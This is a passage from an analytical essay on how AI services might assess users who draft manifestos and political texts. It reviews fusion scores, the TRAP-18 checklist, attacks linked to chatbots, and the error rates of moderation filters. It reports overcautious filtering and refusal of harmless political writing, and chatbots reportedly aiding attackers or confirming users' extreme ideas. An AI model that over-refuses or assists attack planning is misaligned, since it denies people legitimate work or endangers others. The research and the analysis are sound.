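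On essays held back from training, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the questionnaire scores. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put people in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. In a second test, on 97 essays about universities, the program did slightly better than a research assistant who rated them. GPT-4o did better than both when given a few similar essays with their scores.

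*Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (Wright, Lane and Shults, 2026) then tested the program on new kinds of text. One sample was online participants in Britain and Singapore who had described a religious conversion or renewal. Many answers were too short to analyse, so the study applied various minimum lengths, which left between 21 and 58 people. The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.55 and rose with the minimum length. In interviews with 33 churchgoers in Singapore, the correlation was 0.37.

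These results suggest that the program detects something related to fusion in texts it wasn't trained on, which is more than anyone has shown for the Index. But they are modest. With 21 to 25 people, a correlation of 0.55 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8. Across the tests, the average error was between 1.1 and 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone in both samples was discussing religion, so the study provides little evidence about political writing.

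### The case against the Index

Wright and colleagues conclude that the Index is not a valid measure of fusion or violence risk, partly because its fusion component, which counts family words, did not correlate significantly with the questionnaire in any of their tests. In the earlier collection of 871 essays, the correlation was −0.02. Ebner and colleagues could answer that they designed their lists for extremists, and that someone writing about a university has little reason to call anyone a brother. Still, the result is a serious problem for the theory that family words reveal fusion, and it supports ranking family language low when judging a draft.

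They also accuse Ebner and colleagues of circular testing, which means testing a method on the material used to build it. If researchers collect phrases from nine violent manifestos and then score those manifestos by counting the phrases, the manifestos will score highly even if the phrases have nothing to do with violence in general. The criticism is right about tests that reused the manifestos, but it doesn't apply to the test on the six online groups, whose messages played no part in choosing the themes or weights.

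When Wright, An and Ahn ran the Index on the fifteen manifestos without the manual review, it did no better than putting every passage in the same category. Ebner and colleagues consider the review necessary, but an AI service would probably have to leave it out too, so the test is fair for judging users' drafts.

### The same standard for the newer score

In 2025, Wright and colleagues reported that adding their fusion measures to the Index improved its predictions of violence by more than 240%. They cut the fifteen manifestos into passages of about 300 words and trained a program to label each passage violent, extreme or moderate, using Ebner's label for the whole manifesto as the correct answer. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The Index alone scored 0.18, and the new program scored 0.62.

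Most of that gain came from training a program on the Index's own outputs, which raised F1 from 0.18 to 0.53. Replacing the Index's fusion component with the new fusion measures then raised it to 0.62, an improvement of about 17%.

Wright and colleagues' test also has a weakness much like the one they criticise. Different passages from the same manifesto appeared in both the training and test data, though no single passage did. A program that had learned to recognise Hitler's subjects and style from some passages of *Mein Kampf* could label the others correctly without detecting anything about violence. The researchers acknowledge that some of an author's style may carry over, but argue that the amount of material makes the problem small. A better test would use only authors whose writing was left out of training, although fifteen manifestos would provide few such authors.

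The 2026 manifesto test can't show whether the score identifies violent people, because all eighteen texts are by violent authors. Wright, Lane and Shults left out the moderate texts, and the non-violent extreme ones don't appear in their list either. They compared attackers driven by ideology with four who wrote mainly about their own mistreatment, including the Isla Vista attacker. They predicted that these four men would be less fused, since they had no obvious group to be fused with.

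The prediction failed. The aggrieved attackers scored slightly higher, though the difference was negligible (d = 0.056). Wright and colleagues take this as evidence of a different kind of fusion, in which a person sees others as extensions of himself. That may be true, but the program may have been detecting something other than fusion, such as intense writing about oneself. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and it included no peaceful authors for comparison, so it's hard to know how an intense but harmless text would score.

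Even a perfect measure of fusion would not measure violence. In the 2025 collection, one writer with the maximum questionnaire score of 7 wrote an ordinary patriotic essay about being proud of America, disapproving of people who burn the flag, and wanting everyone to work together to improve the country. In their 2025 paper, Wright and colleagues warn against mistaking high fusion for imminent violence and say the score should not replace human judgement. The 2026 paper is less careful and recommends using fusion to narrow the search for potentially violent people online.

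CulturePulse, a company with a commercial interest in the results, funded the 2026 study and collected some of the manifestos. Justin Lane and LeRon Shults co-founded the company and are its chief executive and chief research officer, and Devin Wright is an intern there. They disclose all this and have published their code, so others can check the work. Their verdict on a competing method still needs confirmation from researchers with no commercial stake in it.

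### One user's draft

None of these tools could justify refusing or reporting a user over one draft. The Grievance Dictionary did no better than chance when the texts changed, the Index was built for large collections of messages, and nobody has shown that the fusion score separates violent authors from peaceful ones. High scores on all three wouldn't help much, because the tools partly count the same things, and the fusion score uses some of the Index's counts as inputs.

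All three methods also have a problem specific to AI models, because they assume that the person being assessed wrote the words. If the nurses ask for a stirring declaration and the model writes "sisters and brothers", the model chose the phrase, and a fusion score would not describe the nurses. To create training data for the fusion score, Wright, An and Ahn instructed GPT-4o to write as a person with a given level of fusion, and it produced a devoted essay about environmental sustainability to match the highest score. Even when the user wrote the text, the score might not describe them, because the text could be a translation, a group effort or a speech for a character in a novel.

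Word counting has a modest use with long documents. If a user uploads a 500-page file and asks for a summary, a program could find the passages with the most words about weapons and killing for the model or a human reviewer to examine closely. The decision should then depend on the content of those passages.

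## Judging the conversation around the text

The most worrying thing about the man with the polite letter is his remark, made outside the letter, that he won't be around after Friday. Police, schools and employers also have to interpret such remarks, and a profession called threat assessment specialises in this. Threat assessors identify someone who may be moving towards violence, judge how serious the danger is, and manage the case, for instance by interviewing the person or arranging treatment.

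### Warning behaviours

Reid Meloy, who studied thirty attack manifestos with Julia Kupper, developed one of the main tools, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol or TRAP-18. It is a checklist for people who might attack alone, and only one of its eighteen items is ideology. Allely and Wicks (2022), in *The Feasibility and Utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*, describe eight warning behaviours that usually appear fairly close to an attack:

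- Pathway: researching, planning or preparing an attack.
- Fixation: an abnormal preoccupation with a person or cause.
- Identification: seeing oneself as a fighter or agent of change, often in imitation of earlier attackers.
- Novel aggression: a first violent act, unrelated to the eventual target.
- Energy burst: more frequent or more varied activity connected with the target or cause.
- Leakage: telling someone else, on purpose or not, of violence one intends to commit.
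- Last resort: the belief that violence is the only option left and has to happen now.
- Directly communicated threat: a threat to the target or the police before the attack.

The other ten items are characteristics that develop over a longer time: a personal grievance with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, failure to join an extremist group, dependence on an online community, setbacks in work or study, increasingly absolute thinking, failure to form a lasting sexual relationship, mental disorder, inventiveness in planning, and past criminal violence. Many people who will never hurt anyone have several of these, so a model that held them against users would be hardest on the lonely, the unemployed and the mentally ill.

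An assessor marks each item as present, absent or unknown. The tool has no cut-off score, and assessors aren't supposed to add the items up. A single warning behaviour calls for active management, while someone with only the longer-term characteristics should be monitored. This rule makes sense when somebody has already reported the person as a concern, but if a company applied it to everyone who uses a chatbot, every obsessive campaigner would become an active case.

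Fixation is especially hard to judge from a conversation. Most people are fixated on something, such as their children or a football team. According to Kristinsdottir, Ebner and Whitehouse (2025), in *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities*, fixation becomes pathological when the person withdraws from others, judges in harsh absolutes and stops functioning normally. A model can detect how often a user returns to a subject, but it has no evidence of a lost job or a broken friendship unless the user mentions it.

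The order in which the behaviours appear may also be informative. Meloy writes in Justice Trends, a trade publication, that people are typically preoccupied with a cause before they see themselves as its soldiers, and he calls that self-image a powerful predictor of increased risk. He also considers last-resort statements a predictor of high risk in terrorism cases.

### How good the evidence is

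Allely and Wicks found seventeen studies that used TRAP-18, six of them case studies. All seventeen applied it in hindsight, so the researchers already knew which cases had mattered when they looked for warning behaviours. Kristinsdottir and colleagues cite an estimate, also made in hindsight, that fixation preceded 81% of 377 attacks. A model would need a different figure, the proportion of fixated people who go on to attack. Allely and Wicks think that predicting such rare acts is probably impossible, and they defend the tool as a way of managing cases.

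Kupper and Meloy tested whether assessors could use the checklist on a manifesto alone. They found evidence of 17 of the 18 items across thirty texts. Each text showed two to seven warning behaviours, with an average of 4.5. The most common were leakage, identification, fixation and last resort.

Part of this result comes from how Kupper and Meloy chose the texts. They included only texts that justified violence by stating a grievance, an ideology or a violent plan, and the checklist has an item for each. They also count posting a manifesto or sending it to the press as leakage, so nearly every published attack manifesto would qualify. They had no comparison group of angry manifestos by peaceful authors. It would be useful to know how many warning behaviours an assessor would find in the nurses' declaration. The study discloses that Meloy earns income from the tool.

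In a later experiment, Acklin, Topping and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o assess one real, anonymised case using a teaching guide and a 2,850-word case file (*Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, 2025). Two human experts took three hours and two and a half hours to code the same file. ChatGPT took less than two minutes, and its coding matched both of theirs on all eight warning behaviours.

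ChatGPT did worse on the ten longer-term characteristics. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The two experts agreed on eight of the ten items. They would have agreed on about 52% by chance, so their kappa was (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. Kappa between ChatGPT and the experts ranged from 0.23 to 0.62. When the researchers reworded one item, ChatGPT also changed its answers on two others and now reported a history of criminal violence that neither expert had found.

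So a model can probably apply the warning behaviours to a well-prepared file. But this was one case, five of the eight behaviours were absent from it, and the researchers had told ChatGPT to answer "absent" whenever the evidence was unclear. Meloy co-wrote the paper, and Kupper was one of the two experts. A user's conversation contains much less information than a case file, since nobody has interviewed the family or checked the police records.

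### What a model can see

The table lists things a model might notice in a conversation and matches each to the nearest TRAP-18 warning behaviour. The matching is a judgement and not part of TRAP-18 itself.

| In the conversation | Nearest warning behaviour | Common harmless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A named target with a place or date | Leakage or pathway | A picket outside a company's annual meeting |
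| Questions about weapons, security or someone's daily routine | Pathway | A crime novel, or stewards planning a safe march |
| A statement for release after an event | Leakage | A press release, or a resignation letter |
| Admiration for attackers | Identification | Curiosity about crime or history |
| Despair or thoughts of suicide | Last resort, if joined to talk of violence | Illness, grief or a bad week |
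| A narrower, harsher tone over many sessions | Fixation or energy burst | A campaign approaching its deadline |

Every sign in the first column has an innocent explanation that is much more common than the dangerous one. The signs are stronger evidence together, especially when the innocent explanation for one doesn't fit another. For example, a user planning a picket has reason to name a company and a day, but not to ask when the director walks home.

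A statement meant for release after an event deserves particular care. Campaigners often write these, but they usually expect to be available for questions afterwards, while someone preparing an attack may expect to be dead or in custody. A writer who doesn't expect to be available may still have a harmless reason, such as emigrating.

A user's despair is mostly a reason to worry about their own safety. It becomes a warning about other people's safety when the conversation turns to violence. *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (WKMG ClickOrlando, 2026) reports that the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University lamented to ChatGPT that everybody saw him as a bug, then asked how the country would react to a shooting there.

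Admiration for attackers is a weaker sign in a private conversation than in a finished text. Allen (2025) reports in *You Talkin' to Me?* that thousands of people have chatted with bots modelled on murderers, and he thinks many of them are merely curious, like other true-crime fans. But some attackers do start this way. David (2026) reports in *From Blackpill Fatalism to Misanthropy* that a 16-year-old who attacked his former school in Schongau, Germany, in July 2026 had posted clips glorifying earlier attackers and left a 19-page manifesto. A model should consider whether the user is asking about the killer or wants to be like him. A user who asks why the Christchurch attacker wrote an interview with himself is doing what Kupper did, but asking how to be remembered alongside him suggests that the user wants to imitate him.

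### Signs of ordinary advocacy

A model that looks only for warning signs will find some in almost any heated conversation, so it should also look for evidence that the user is engaged in ordinary politics.

One sign of legitimate advocacy is an organisation behind the text. If the nurses mention a committee, a disagreement over the wording and a colleague who wants the second paragraph cut, other people will read the draft before anyone acts on it. A public event is another sign, because somebody planning an attack has to hide at least part of the plan, whereas the nurses want as many people as possible to know about 1 May, including the press and probably the police.

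The third is a demand that someone could grant. The health authority can keep the hospital open, and if it did, the nurses would stop. By contrast, someone who writes a last-resort statement has stopped expecting anything from the people he addresses. The fourth is an audience the user wants to persuade, as when users ask whether a line will put off pensioners or whether the tone is too harsh for the local paper.

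These signs are easy to fake, and some harmful texts have them. After the Southport riots, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove several posts, including one that advertised a public gathering. The absence of these signs is also weak evidence of harm. A student writing her first manifesto alone has no committee, a dissident may have good reasons not to mention his, and nobody can grant a demand such as the abolition of capitalism. The signs are most useful when they explain something that would otherwise look like a warning sign, such as a date or a sudden burst of activity.

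### The Pirkkala stabbing

The attack in Pirkkala, Finland, is probably the best-documented case involving both a manifesto and a chatbot. On 20 May 2025, a 16-year-old boy emailed a manifesto to the newspaper Iltalehti and, just afterward, stabbed three 14-year-old girls in a school corridor. All three survived.

The text is unusual. *Prompted to Harm* (Solea, 2025) describes a single page of bullet points in Finnish, with the date, place and intended victims at the top and a ten-point plan for the day at the end. The writer wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". He called himself an atheist existentialist, listed his favourite games and films, and wrote that he had been preparing for six months. He set out hardly any grievance and claimed no group or cause.

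It is fairly certain that the boy wrote the manifesto. On the day of the attack, police told the Finnish outlet MTV Uutiset that they had no reason to doubt the text was the suspect's but could not yet confirm it. Two days later, the lead investigator spoke of a "very strong assumption" that it was his, according to the same outlet. By the time of the verdict, the outlet was calling it his without qualification. The court convicted him of three attempted murders and found that he had sought to kill and to become famous. It imposed no punishment because he was not criminally responsible, and he went into involuntary psychiatric care.

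The chatbot's part is harder to establish. There are three separate claims, with different sources:

- The boy used ChatGPT in his preparations. This comes from the manifesto itself. An attacker has no obvious reason to invent it, but he was writing for an audience.
- He made hundreds of searches using AI. This comes from the police, as reported in Yle's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*. The subjects included how to injure people, school shootings, police procedures, hiding evidence and manifestos. This is the strongest evidence, though it doesn't identify ChatGPT as the tool he used for all of them.
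- ChatGPT helped write the manifesto. Nobody has confirmed this. Solea calls it "plausible, though not confirmed" that the boy used it to structure the ten-point plan or to rephrase other passages, and she points out that no technology can reliably detect which parts of a text came from a chatbot.

Later accounts tend to blur these claims. Solea's own article says early on that the manifesto was "allegedly written with the aid of ChatGPT". Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, writes that the boy used ChatGPT over a six-month period, but the manifesto gives six months as the length of his preparations as a whole. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* (2026) refers more carefully to queries "described as involving AI". In July 2025, Baumgartner noted that OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged that the boy used ChatGPT.

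It also remains unclear what the chatbot answered, whether it ever refused, and whether all the queries went to one service. If the queries were spread over several tools or many separate chats, each model may have had little context.

The boy's page had no "we", no enemy people and no family language, so it lacked most of the content features researchers look for. It was alarming because it announced a plan. A model that saw only the paragraph about games and films would have had no reason for concern, and a question about manifestos would, on its own, look like homework. The combination of manifestos, school shootings and hiding evidence is much harder to explain. A model that looked only for a named victim would also have missed him. The girls were strangers to him, and the court found that in practice the victims were whoever happened to be sitting on a bench he had picked in advance.

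### What a stated purpose is worth

Users often explain that they are writing a novel or doing research. Such claims are usually true, and the model usually can't check them.

How much a claim should count depends on how often people who want propaganda would make it too. Suppose that 95 out of every 100 people who ask for a villain's call to arson are writing fiction. If 80% of the writers mention a novel and 80% of the others pretend to have one, the model learns nothing from the claim. If only 40% of the others pretend, then 76 writers and 2 others make the claim, so about 97% of the people making it are writers. That is only slightly higher than 95%, so the main reason for reassurance is still that nearly everyone who asks for this is a writer.

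Details about a project are better evidence of its purpose than the user's claim alone, particularly if they affect what the user asks for. A novelist may want her villain to contradict something he said in chapter three, or want one listener in the crowd to have doubts. The villain's speech has to sound persuasive, but it doesn't need the address of a real ministry. If she then asks for a version without the character's name, laid out as a leaflet, the request no longer matches the purpose she gave.

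Fiction is least convincing as an explanation when the user also asks practical questions. *ChatGPT Helped “Sadistic” School Shooter Build 3D-Printed Weapons* (Armed with Reason, 2026) quotes a Mother Jones investigation reporting that the attacker who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026 used ChatGPT for narrative fantasies about mass shootings and, in the same period, to discuss explosives and suicide. Writing a story can explain the fantasies but not the discussions of explosives and suicide.

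A model can also check whether a request fits the user's stated research purpose. Acklin and colleagues gave a model evidence of a real man's threats and fixation and asked for an analysis, which fitted their purpose. A model that reacted only to the subject might have treated the psychologists as suspects. A user who says he studies extremism but asks for a new manifesto, more stirring than the original, should be able to explain why the study needs it.

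Asking about purpose helps when at least two plausible answers would lead the model to do different things. It helps most when any good speechwriter would ask the same question, such as who will read this or what should happen next. The model could ask the man with the letter what is happening on Friday. If he is retiring, he will probably say so, and if he is desperate, he may say that too, since people who want to be stopped or helped sometimes answer honestly.

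Asking users to explain a request achieves little when no answer would change the outcome, such as when a user wants a text urging readers to kill a named neighbour. If every tenants' group has to justify its leaflet, honest users lose time and feel accused, and dishonest users learn which answer works. A vague answer isn't proof of bad intent, since a dissident may not want to tell an American company who her friends are.

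### Long conversations and memory

Someone who talks politics with a model every day for months will eventually say something that looks bad out of context. If each harmless session had a 2% chance of containing an alarming sentence, a user with a hundred sessions would have an 87% chance of writing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). A model that collected such sentences would end up suspecting the users who talk to it most, whether or not they were dangerous.

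Political conversations also become harsher for good reasons. The nurses will be angrier in the week before the closure than they were in the spring, and they will write more often and about little else. An assessor could mark this as fixation and an energy burst. If the model became colder or slipped in warnings about extremism, the nurses would reasonably conclude that it disapproved of their cause. Other users might keep their views to themselves or switch to a less careful service.

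Varga argues that companies should watch how conversations develop over weeks and months, because moderation that catches individual harmful outputs misses gradual escalation. He wants them to monitor patterns of escalation, not what users believe. He would look for growing fixation, a narrowing grievance, language that rehearses an act, and practical research. Rehearsal and practical research separate the nurses from an attacker fairly well, but fixation and a narrowing grievance don't. Varga has developed a product that monitors conversations with AI, so he has a commercial interest in the recommendation.

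Such monitoring depends on what the system retains. A model without memory assesses each session separately, so it can't detect a change of tone between sessions. One with memory could connect a request for a manifesto today with a question about weapons last month. The Riedman Report's *ChatGPT advised school shooter before rural Minnesota attack* describes a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, which alleges that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" between months of talk about Nazis, loneliness and past shootings. Such connections are much easier to see once the outcome is known.

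Memory may also make a model more harmful. Allen describes how a chatbot that remembers a user and mirrors his mood can confirm his worst ideas, and cites a study suggesting that agreeable answers may make people more extreme in their attitudes and more confident in them. He thinks chatbots will push people to violence only in rare cases, mostly involving people who are already severely unwell. Threat assessors told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots had played a part in several of their investigations, and one suspected that more people were vulnerable than the profession had expected. Those cases are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the chatbot mattered.

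A model may remember only a short summary of an earlier conversation, which is easy to misread. "User wants to burn down the ministry" could accurately describe a user's plan, or it could be a careless summary of a conversation about the novelist's villain. Two people may also share an account. If an old remark would affect how the model treats a new request, it is better for the model to reread the original exchange if it can, or to mention the remark and let the user explain it.

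## Running an automatic filter

Developers usually use the term "filter" or "guard model" for a classifier that checks requests and drafts. It is fast and takes little enough compute to run on every message. It labels what a text contains, such as hatred or a call to violence, whereas the research tools for scoring language are meant to measure something about the author.

### From text to decision

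The filter gives a text a score for each of its categories. The company running the service picks a threshold for each category, and the filter flags the text if any score is above its threshold. Suppose a filter gives the fishermen's harbour flyer 0.55 for threats and 0.03 for hatred (invented scores). It would flag the flyer if the threshold for threats were 0.5, but not if it were 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

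OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes a free filter that scores text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories. A score is the filter's confidence that the text belongs in the category, not a measure of how violent the text is or how dangerous its author is. In the guide's example, the filter correctly flags a frame from a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86, although there is nothing wrong with the film.

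For this reason OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. A company can also log the text, send it to a reviewer or have a larger model read it. It has to recheck its thresholds from time to time because OpenAI keeps upgrading the filter, so the same text may score differently next year.

### Which categories would catch a manifesto

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* and Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma each document a filter that anyone can download. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* (May 2026) describes one that applies whatever written policy the developer supplies, rather than categories of its own. These filters can check the request, the draft or both.

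| Filter | What it should catch in a manifesto | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Threats; hatred based on race, religion and similar traits; any depiction of violence | 13 scores and an overall flag |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Encouraging or endorsing terrorism, murder, arson or vandalism; dehumanizing people for their race, religion and similar traits | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the categories |
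| ShieldGemma (Google) | Promotion of terrorism; calls to violence against protected groups; dehumanization; physical threats | Yes or no, with a probability |
| CoPE-B (Zentropi) | Whatever the policy describes | 0 or 1 |

None of the three fixed lists has a separate category for extremism. OpenAI's violence category is so broad that a memorial speech about a massacre could score highly. Llama Guard's is narrower because it covers only text that enables, encourages or endorses a crime.

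Some filters target political dissent. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one with a category called "subversive political advocacy", which covers propaganda for fundamentally changing a political system, and another that includes illegal protests. This filter would, by design, flag the *Communist Manifesto* and probably the harbour blockade. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a category for politically sensitive topics. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran it on sentences that four filters for cleaning training data had passed, and 22.8% of its flags were in this category. A developer who installs such a filter without reading the category list could enforce political rules by accident.

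### Filters that read a policy

A written policy can make distinctions that a fixed category misses. For manifestos it might read like this invented one:

> Flag text that urges readers to injure or kill people, or in which the author announces that he will. Do not flag text that reports, quotes or condemns such a call. Do not flag calls for strikes, blockades or sit-ins.

It is hard to get a filter to apply the policy instead of reacting to whatever looks offensive. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained the first version of their model on the same posts with contradictory labels. A post might break a strict hate speech policy in one example and comply with a lenient one in the next, so a model that ignored the policy would get one of them wrong.

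An automatic filter only works if its policies are clear. To find ambiguities, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each policy, labelled the same texts under both wordings, and examined the texts that got different labels. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels almost always agreed.

Other models follow their instructions less closely. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that models given one specific criterion sometimes applied broad ideas of safety instead, for instance by blocking requests that merely mentioned harmful procedures. Such a model might flag a historian's question about an attack manifesto even under the policy above.

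### Checking the request or the draft

A filter that checks requests catches problems before the model has written anything, while one that checks drafts gives the model a chance to answer a worrying request safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking requests prevented more violations than checking drafts, but it also raised the refusal rate more.

Showing the filter the request and the draft together helps, because either one alone can mislead it. ShieldGemma's format allows this. If a teacher pastes in a fascist pamphlet from the 1930s and asks for a list of its rhetorical tricks, the filter may well flag the request because it contains the whole pamphlet, even though the draft is only an analysis. When a novelist asks for a villain's speech, the request explains the context, but the draft contains only a call to burn down a ministry.

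A filter that checks a model's draft replies can flag a refusal if the refusal discusses the harmful subject, according to OpenAI. When a service displays a reply word by word, OpenAI's scores arrive only after the model has finished, so the user may have already read the text.

A filter can also block a text that the model would have written. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* describes SpeechMap, a 2025 project in which a pseudonymous developer put controversial prompts to dozens of models. For models hosted on Microsoft's Azure service, a separate moderation layer blocked nearly 60% of the prompts. Many of the prompts were deliberately offensive, so the layer presumably blocks ordinary political writing much less often. Still, a user whose request is blocked this way could easily blame the model.

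### Published accuracy

The documentation for these four filters gives no accuracy figures for manifestos or extremist writing. The nearest figures are for violence and hate speech. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking texts that the filter flags. These are Zentropi's results for its own filter and some alternatives, including general-purpose models:

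| Model | Violence: precision | Violence: recall | Hate speech: precision | Hate speech: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoPE-B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

I would not put much weight on the ranking.

Zentropi sells the winning filter and wrote the policies for the test, while Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were built around other definitions. Despite this advantage, three in ten of the winning filter's violence flags were wrong. The violence test appears to have included only 39 rule-breaking texts, since every recall figure is consistent with that number.

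OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results from September 2024, using a measure that summarises precision across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The filter scores 0.875 for violence and 0.790 for hate, but only 0.711 for hate with threats and 0.637 for harassment with threats, the two categories that matter most for an attack manifesto. Part of the drop may come from threats being rarer in the test data, which lowers this measure.

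Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 catches 69% of harmful English texts and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones. These are averages over 13 categories, including copyright and medical advice, so they are a poor guide to how well the filter handles political writing.

A filter can also look strict in one test and lax in another. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, found that the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. But in Zentropi's violence test, ShieldGemma missed 95% of the violations. A company therefore has to test a filter on manifestos to know how it treats them.

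### Rare cases and false alarms

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. In a hypothetical example, 20 out of 1,000,000 requests for political writing come from people planning violence, and a filter catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,018 requests, of which only 18 come from people planning violence.

- True alarms: 0.9 × 20 = 18.
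- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,980 ≈ 10,000.
- Share of alarms that are true: 18 ÷ 10,018 ≈ 0.18%.

About 556 of every 557 people flagged are harmless. If the filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless people, false alarms fall to about 1,000 and the share of flags that are correct rises to about 1.8%. Catching all 20 planners instead of 18 would barely change either figure, because the false alarms come from the much larger harmless group.

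The false-alarm rate could be higher than 1%. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a new guard model wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of safe requests that contain alarming words. Most everyday requests are easier to classify than these prompts, but manifestos are full of alarming words. At 4%, the invented service would have about 40,000 false alarms.

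A second sign helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Suppose the service also looks for questions about a named person's movements, and finds them in half of the true cases but only 1% of the false alarms. That leaves 9 true alarms and 100 false ones, so the share of true alarms rises from 0.18% to about 8%. But the service now misses 11 of the 20 planners, and more than nine in ten of the people it still flags are harmless.

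Real warning signs are seldom independent. The harmless people the filter flags include crime novelists, historians and reporters, who are also unusually likely to ask about victims' movements. If the second sign appears in 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, 1,000 false alarms remain, and only 0.9% of the remaining alarms are true.

The same problem appears in real data. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) had several models look for extremist documents among 200,000 from a public collection of AI training text. They estimate that about 1 in 2,000 was extremist or hateful, a far higher rate than that of planners in the invented example. Using Berger's definition of extremism, one model flagged 1,356 documents, and a second model confirmed only 286 of them.

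Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 texts that a more cautious model had flagged and the second model had confirmed. Ten were extremist, and two of those explicitly called for violence. Six more were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and four were news articles about extremism or terrorism. The two models presumably reacted to the same words, so the second model's confirmation added less evidence than it seemed to.

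### Labelling a text and predicting an act

Recognising a text that openly calls for violence is much easier than predicting whether its author will commit any, because the evidence for the label is in the text. If a leaflet tells readers to burn a hostel with the crews inside, two readers can agree on the label, and anyone who doubts it can reread the leaflet. Chakrabarti and colleagues relied on this when they trained their filter, leaving out any rule that required "inferring the intentions of authors" because the filter's answer had to follow from the policy and the text.

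Whether an author will attack depends on things outside the text, such as whether he has a weapon, loses his nerve or has a brother who talks him out of it. There are also very few attackers to learn from, and nobody can check most predictions, because a flagged person who does nothing may have been harmless all along or may have changed his mind.

Calls to violence are also more common than attacks. Suppose that 2,000 of the million requests would produce a text that openly calls for violence, again an invented figure. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest makes 1,800 correct flags and 998 wrong ones, so 64% of its flags are right. With the same error rates, 1.8% of flags were right when the target was people planning violence. Most of the 1,800 correctly flagged requests would still come from novelists, students and people venting anger. A correct label can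 be a reason to look at the text again, but it gives very little information about the user.

### What filters get wrong

In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). The table gives the services' error rates on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements whose hatred is mostly implied, and HateXplain, a collection of short posts by people, with more open abuse.

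| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

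Every service missed far more hatred when the language was polite and wrongly flagged far more texts when it was rough. A filter may therefore pass a calm manifesto on why a minority has to disappear but flag an angry tenants' leaflet. OpenAI released its current filter after these tests, so its results may have improved.

Words for religions and minorities caused many of the errors. On ToxiGen, "Muslim" and "Christians" were among the five words that contributed most to false alarms in OpenAI's filter, and "Hindu" and "Mormon" were among the five for Google's. Google's filter flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only half were hateful. An open letter from a mosque after an arson attack has to name Muslims and describe violence, and it may quote the threats the mosque received, so a filter could flag it for several reasons.

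Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of the false alarms. For OpenAI, 15% were neutral statements that named a group, 12% were descriptive statements, 10% were slurs that a group had reclaimed, 7% involved dialect, such as African-American English, and 6% were counter-speech (replies that challenge hatred). Counter-speech often repeats the words it opposes, and quotation causes false alarms for the same reason. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often the filter flags dialect or counter-speech. In another 10% of cases, the researchers thought the filter was right and the original label was wrong.

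In languages other than English, filters both miss harmful texts and wrongly flag harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 catches only 43% of harmful texts across seven such languages, compared with 69% in English, but it also wrongly flags fewer harmless ones (3% against 11%). In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested filters on prompts from Taiwan. The strongest existing filter wrongly flagged about 3.9% of the harmless prompts, while their own filter, trained on local text, wrongly flagged about 0.2%. They attribute many of the existing filters' errors to regional political terms, local slang and the mixing of Taiwanese Hokkien with Mandarin. They work for a Taiwanese telecoms company and were testing their own product, but a filter would plausibly misread political vocabulary from a place poorly represented in its training data.

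### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what happens after the filter flags a request. If a larger model just rereads the conversation, 10,000 false alarms in a million requests use some extra computing time and the users never notice. But if the filter blocks the text, 10,000 people don't get the leaflets and speeches they asked for.

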